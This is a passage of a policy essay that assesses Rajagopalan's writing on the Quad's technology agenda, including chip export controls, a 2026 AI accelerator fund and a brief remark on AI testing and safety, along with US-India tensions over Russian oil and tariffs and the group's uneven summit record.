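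She concludes that the United States is unlikely to relax the controls as long as its rivalry with China lasts and China uses the technology to strengthen its armed forces. This is one of her few testable predictions, and it did not hold up well. In December 2025 Trump said he would let Nvidia sell its H200, a powerful AI chip, to approved customers in China in return for a quarter of the revenue, although the rivalry continued and China was still using AI for military purposes. Rajagopalan had expected politics to override business interests, but she did not consider that a president might bargain with the controls.

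### The Quad's "Super Intelligence" accelerator

Before its foreign ministers met in Atlanta on 31 October 2026, the Quad had worked on AI mainly through its 2021 standards contact group and its farming research. At the meeting, the ministers announced a fund called the Quad SI Accelerator, in which "SI" stands for "Super Intelligence". AI researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than any human, but according to a footnote, the term refers to artificial intelligence in Australia, India and Japan. Those three governments apparently accepted the American wording on condition that they could define it.

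The leaders affirmed the accelerator in Manila on 17 November. According to the text from the Prime Minister of Australia, it should "coordinate and fund efforts" to support access to trusted AI across the Indo-Pacific, help countries deploy it and give them technical assistance. The leaders did not say who would run it or which countries would come first.

The ministers also gave no budget for the accelerator. Jha reported that in Atlanta they stated only an intention to provide "more than $85 million" for access to trusted technology, "including through" the accelerator, so some of the money may go elsewhere. They did not give each country's share or explain how they would distribute the money.

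Even if all $85 million went to the accelerator, it would equal only about 3 per cent of the cost of Micron's plant in Gujarat. Spread over a region, it could pay for advisers, training and some subsidised access to existing AI services, but not for much computing infrastructure. It could still help win customers for American AI before Chinese companies do. Small governments often lack the staff to choose and install AI systems, and whoever helps them first may keep their business for years.

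The leaders did not define "trusted" AI. If they used the word as in their 2022 supply-chain principles, it would mostly refer to the supplier's independence. A government also needs to know whether the system gives correct answers, resists misuse and does what its operators intend, because an independent supplier could still sell a system that fails in these ways.

### AI safety

Rajagopalan does not address this second kind of trust in her iCET article or either of her pieces on chip controls. She treats AI as a field for joint research, a subject for standards, a product that depends on scarce chips, and a source of military power. She does not discuss how to test AI systems, how they might fail, or how governments could keep control of very capable ones.

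This is partly because she was writing about trade and security policy for a general readership, and the official documents she was summarising said little about safety either. But the omission matters most in defence, where she quotes the American claim that AI can speed up military decisions only to explain why Washington wants to deny the technology to China. Faster decisions also leave officers less time to notice that a system is wrong, whether it is Indian, American or Chinese.

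The standards work she favours could cover some of this. If the four governments agreed on how to test an AI system before a ministry or an air force used it, they would have a much more useful definition of "trusted" than they have now. She asks them to write rules together but does not say what the rules on AI should require.

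## Can the four governments act together?

Joint technology rules and shared supply chains would require each Quad government to rely on the other three for years, whoever wins the next election. Yet their leaders did not meet from September 2024 to November 2026, mainly because the United States and India had fallen out. Rajagopalan argued both before and during that gap that worry about China will keep the four countries together. She has been less consistent about summits and about whether the Quad must criticise China by name.

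### Hard security, 2023 and 2024

In *Hard Security Back in Focus at the Quad Foreign Ministers Meet* (March 2023), Rajagopalan wrote that the group was returning to maritime security, counterterrorism and cyber security after turning to vaccines and public health during the pandemic. She called Ukraine "a sore spot" because India would not join the others in condemning Russia's invasion. The ministers agreed to call for a "just and lasting peace" without naming Russia. India usually asked both sides to show restraint, but the ministers did not ask this of Ukraine, and she saw a "slight but significant shift" in India's position. That is a lot to infer from an omission, and India's imports of Russian oil reached new highs that spring.

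She also warned that building a group around security is much harder than building one around other subjects, "especially for countries like India". The United States already had military alliances with Japan and Australia, so only India would be doing something new. Technology suited the Quad so well partly because India could work on 5G or chips without appearing to join an alliance.

Rajagopalan cited the ministers' joint appearance at the Raisina Dialogue, a conference in New Delhi, as a sign of the Quad's "growing seriousness". At the same event, Japan's foreign minister, Yoshimasa Hayashi, said that the Quad was "not for security issues, nor military issues". Her article doesn't mention the remark, but eighteen months later she quoted it as an example of what was going wrong.

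She did so in an article with Justin Bassi, ASPI's executive director, published days before the leaders' summit in Delaware. Bassi and Rajagopalan (2024) argued in *Quad leaders face pivotal chance to renew relevance beyond a GINO* that China could no longer break up the Quad and would try to reduce it to a "grouping in name only". They thought members were helping China by playing down the Quad's security role. They wanted the leaders to condemn China's behaviour at sea, explicitly support the Philippines, and publish a plan that included building military capacity in the region. Myers (2024) observed in *Despite doubts, the Quad is here to stay* that the leaders used stronger language on security than before, but they still did not name China.

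### The quarrel over Russia and tariffs

Rajagopalan gives her fullest account of mistrust within the Quad in *India, the US and the Quad* (Rajagopalan 2025), which ASPI's magazine, The Strategist, published on 6 August 2025. The article replaced an earlier one that the magazine had withdrawn two days before without giving a reason.

She reports that Russia's share of India's crude oil imports had grown from less than 1 per cent to about 40 per cent since the invasion of Ukraine. She also cites an estimate by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air that India bought more than €200 billion of Russian fossil fuels between the invasion and March 2025. The estimate seems too high, since India's trade statistics show about $170 billion of imports of all kinds from Russia in the three financial years to March 2025. Russia supplied 36 per cent of India's arms imports in 2020–24, half its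 share a decade earlier.

Rajagopalan says little about how these purchases would hold up technology work. One obvious obstacle is secrecy. In 2019 the United States expelled Turkey from its F-35 fighter programme for buying the Russian S-400 air defence system, which it feared could gather data on the aircraft. India operates the S-400 too. The objection to oil purchases is that they give Russia money for the war. Washington punishes the buyer, and the resulting dispute damages the rest of the relationship. She warned that escalation could stall the Quad's work on technology standards, infrastructure and supply chains.

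Rajagopalan asks India to recognise that Russia's partnership with China harms Indian security, and that Moscow would side with Beijing if it had to choose. She asks the United States to accept that India cannot cut its ties with Russia overnight, and to offer "real alternatives" to Russian weapons. She wants Australia, which India and the United States both trust, to quietly help bridge their differences.

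Her claim about Moscow's choice is plausible but unproven. Russia kept supplying arms to India after Indian and Chinese soldiers killed one another on the border in 2020. Russia now depends on China far more than it did then, which supports her view, but India has reason to fear that abandoning Moscow would speed up the alignment she describes.

She is also ambivalent about American pressure. She writes that hedging is "no longer a sustainable option for India" and calls the pressure necessary, but she fears it will push India into a "defensive crouch". She had already noticed that tariffs were uniting India's left and right in scepticism towards the United States. She does not say how much pressure would be counterproductive.

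On the day Rajagopalan's article appeared, Trump ordered a 25 per cent tariff on Indian goods, on top of an earlier 25 per cent, because India was buying Russian oil. Nautiyal (2026) reported in *Trump tests the soul of the Quad*, an opinion article for The Pioneer, that monthly Indian exports to the United States fell from $8.8 billion in May 2025 to $5.5 billion in September. Trump's claims to have mediated a ceasefire between India and Pakistan also angered New Delhi.

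India was due to host the next leaders' summit. According to the Lowy Institute's *The Quad needs ASEAN more than ASEAN needs the Quad*, the governments planned it first for November 2025 and then for early 2026, but did not hold it either time. Nautiyal says that Trump wanted a trade agreement ready before he would visit. The Stimson Center's *Takeaways from the Quad Foreign Ministers Meeting* says only that the downturn in relations "more than likely" sank the summit.

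Officials kept working together in the meantime, but contact between ministers also suffered. The foreign ministers met in January and July 2025 but not again until May 2026, a gap of almost eleven months that covered the worst of the tariff dispute.

### New Delhi and Manila

Rajagopalan and Bassi published *No, the Quad isn’t dead. This week’s foreign ministers’ meeting proves it* in The Strategist the day before the foreign ministers met in New Delhi on 26 May 2026. They argue that even a second year without a summit "should cause no alarm", because foreign ministers drive the Quad forward and leaders' meetings would be "just the icing on the cake". They describe tensions between members as temporary, but the challenge from China as "as permanent as anything gets in international relations".

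Bassi and Rajagopalan compare the Quad with Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which holds no leaders' summits and whose importance nobody doubts. The comparison is weak because Five Eyes rests on long-standing agreements between large agencies that exchange intelligence every day, so it hardly needs leaders to keep it going. The Quad has no comparable arrangements and needs political attention much more. The eleven-month gap between ministerial meetings also shows that a quarrel between leaders can interrupt the ministerial contact that the article relies on.

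The New Delhi meeting restored some confidence. The ministers adopted the minerals framework and agreed to build a port in Fiji, and India got a public American commitment to the group. But Asia Society Australia's *Briefing MONTHLY #96* (2026) noted that the ministers still did not commit to a leaders' summit, and that Fiji had not been at the meeting. They met again in Manila on 22 July, and StratNews Global's *Quad Ministers Reconvene, Summit Elusive* (2026) reported that there was still no date for a summit.

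The leaders finally met on 17 November, also in Manila, during the summit of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states. It was Trump's first Quad summit, and he was due to go on to China. Edgard Kagan, a former American diplomat quoted in IANS's *Quad meeting puts India in focus on Trump Asia trip* (2026), thought meeting the Quad first would remind President Xi Jinping of Washington's regional partners. He also thought the summit was important for repairing relations with India. Hindustan Times' *Beyond the optics of a quiet Quad* (2026) called the meeting brief and largely overlooked, but credited it with practical progress.

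The most concrete result was military. In a text published by the Prime Minister of Australia, the leaders announced a maritime surveillance programme and said that their patrol aircraft would fly together in a Quad exercise for the first time in 2027. This is close to what Bassi and Rajagopalan asked for in 2024, when they called for specific plans instead of general talk about maritime security. The leaders did not meet their other requests. They again did not name China, and they offered no explicit support to the Philippines, although they were meeting in its capital.

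The day after the summit, Rajagopalan welcomed the "hard-security elements" in Business Standard's *Quad taking Indo-Pacific security more seriously now, say analysts* (2026). She said she was glad to see progress in tracking China's activities "even if we do not explicitly name China most of the time". In 2024 she had treated naming China as essential. The new position is easier to defend, because a coastguard can use surveillance to locate Chinese ships whether or not the leaders' text names China.

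In May, Rajagopalan said that nobody should be alarmed if the Quad held no summit in 2026. In November, she said that "symbolism matters, especially at the highest political level", and that without a 2026 summit many analysts, and China, would have concluded that the Quad was "dying a second death". The two statements are just about compatible, since a group can be working well while others believe it is dying. But that belief is itself harmful. For example, a company deciding whether to build a refinery for Quad customers has to guess whether the Quad will exist in ten years. Her November view is the better one, and it means that the two-year gap did more harm than she had allowed.

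### Is Washington the unreliable member?

The case against Washington rests on its decisions rather than Trump's manners. The United States put a 50 per cent tariff on India while courting it as a partner. Its National Security Strategy ranked the Western Hemisphere above the Indo-Pacific, as the Stimson Center notes, and in June 2026 the Pentagon dropped "Indo" from the name of its Indo-Pacific Command. Ken Moriyasu of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, told Business Standard that India should not "overread" Quad statements, because they represent the State Department and "certainly not the Pentagon". Even under Biden, the 2024 summit was held in Delaware at his request, although it was India's turn to host.

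There is also evidence on the other side. Secretary of State Rubio has met his Quad counterparts five times since January 2025. Mohan (2026), in *India, the United States and the Idea of a Balanced Asia*, notes that Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth reaffirmed a few days after the New Delhi meeting that Washington wants to preserve a balance of power in Asia with partners such as India. And Trump did come to Manila. But a Business Standard editorial, *Quad summit reassures India but leaves its strategic role uncertain* (2026), judged that the summit did little to change the Quad's limited role in American strategy.

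Rajagopalan answers that the United States needs the Quad because China is too strong for it to manage through bilateral deals alone. This may well be true, but it only shows what Washington ought to do, and her critics complain that Washington often does something else. In the May article, she and Bassi urge Australia, Japan and India to invest more in their own security, so that Washington does not think they are leaving the burden to it. That would help with a complaint about free-riding, but it would not have spared India the tariffs, which were about trade and Russian oil.

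The Lowy Institute's *Can Quad keep momentum without leaders summit* suggests that if American attention is inconsistent, the other three governments should do more to sustain the Quad. This could work for some of Rajagopalan's technology programme. Australia and Japan already process rare earths together, and the three governments can prepare a common position on 6G standards. But they can't replace American AI chips or fighter engines, so her argument doesn't resolve the problem of an unreliable Washington for those technologies.

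### Does the Quad have a purpose beyond China?

The Indian strategist Brahma Chellaney made the harshest version of this criticism on the same day that Bassi and Rajagopalan declared the Quad alive. In *What's the purpose of the Quad?*, Chellaney (2026) called it "a Potemkin alliance" that looks intact but is hollow. A Lowy Institute commentary made a similar criticism, arguing that the Quad now praises ASEAN because it is "in search of relevance".

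If the Quad exists only to respond to China, it depends on how each government feels about China that year. Rajagopalan replies that the Chinese challenge is permanent. But her own history of the Quad weakens this reply, because its members abandoned it after 2007 for fear of angering Beijing. She blames Australia and India in the 2024 article, but Australia and the United States in the 2025 one. Either way, governments that faced the same rising power decided to placate it. China has since become more aggressive, which makes a repeat less likely, but all four countries still want to trade with it.

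She came closest to stating a broader purpose in August 2025, when she wrote of a regional order "where coercion is constrained and sovereignty respected". That standard would also apply to the tariffs Washington was then using to try to change where India buys its oil, yet she contrasts US-India ties with China's "coercive" relationships.

She gives a better reply in her work on supply chains. A second source of rare earths or telecoms equipment protects buyers from mine closures and price rises as well as from Beijing, so it would remain useful even if relations with China improved. Yet her articles on the Quad's cohesion since 2024 include only a few lines on technology.

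### Would a quieter Quad last longer?

On the most favourable reading, the Quad works best away from public attention. The Lowy Institute's *The Quad’s work does not stop between summits* argues that the Quad's informality is an advantage, because the four governments can cooperate where their interests meet without first settling differences over issues such as Russia. Officials and ministers do most of the substantive work, and they continued it through the gap between summits. Asialink's *Quad passes its most critical test* likewise found claims of the Quad's death unconvincing, even after the Pentagon renamed its command.

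Rajagopalan accepted most of this in May 2026. But her 2024 warning about a "grouping in name only" points to its weakness, which is that outsiders can't easily tell whether a quiet group is working. Participants in a workshop described in the United States Studies Centre's *Meeting the moment* said that the Quad had struggled to deliver on many of its announcements, and advised it to cut a "sprawling" agenda to a few priorities. The patrol exercise is a good model because anyone can check in 2027 whether the aircraft flew. Few of the Quad's technology promises have a date and a result that outsiders could check so easily.

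The May article also proposes extending the Quad's meetings to defence and "tech-focused" ministers. The idea takes up half a sentence, but it may be the article's most useful suggestion for her technology programme, because foreign ministers don't usually control chip subsidies, radio spectrum or what the armed forces buy. The leaders did not take up the proposal in Manila.
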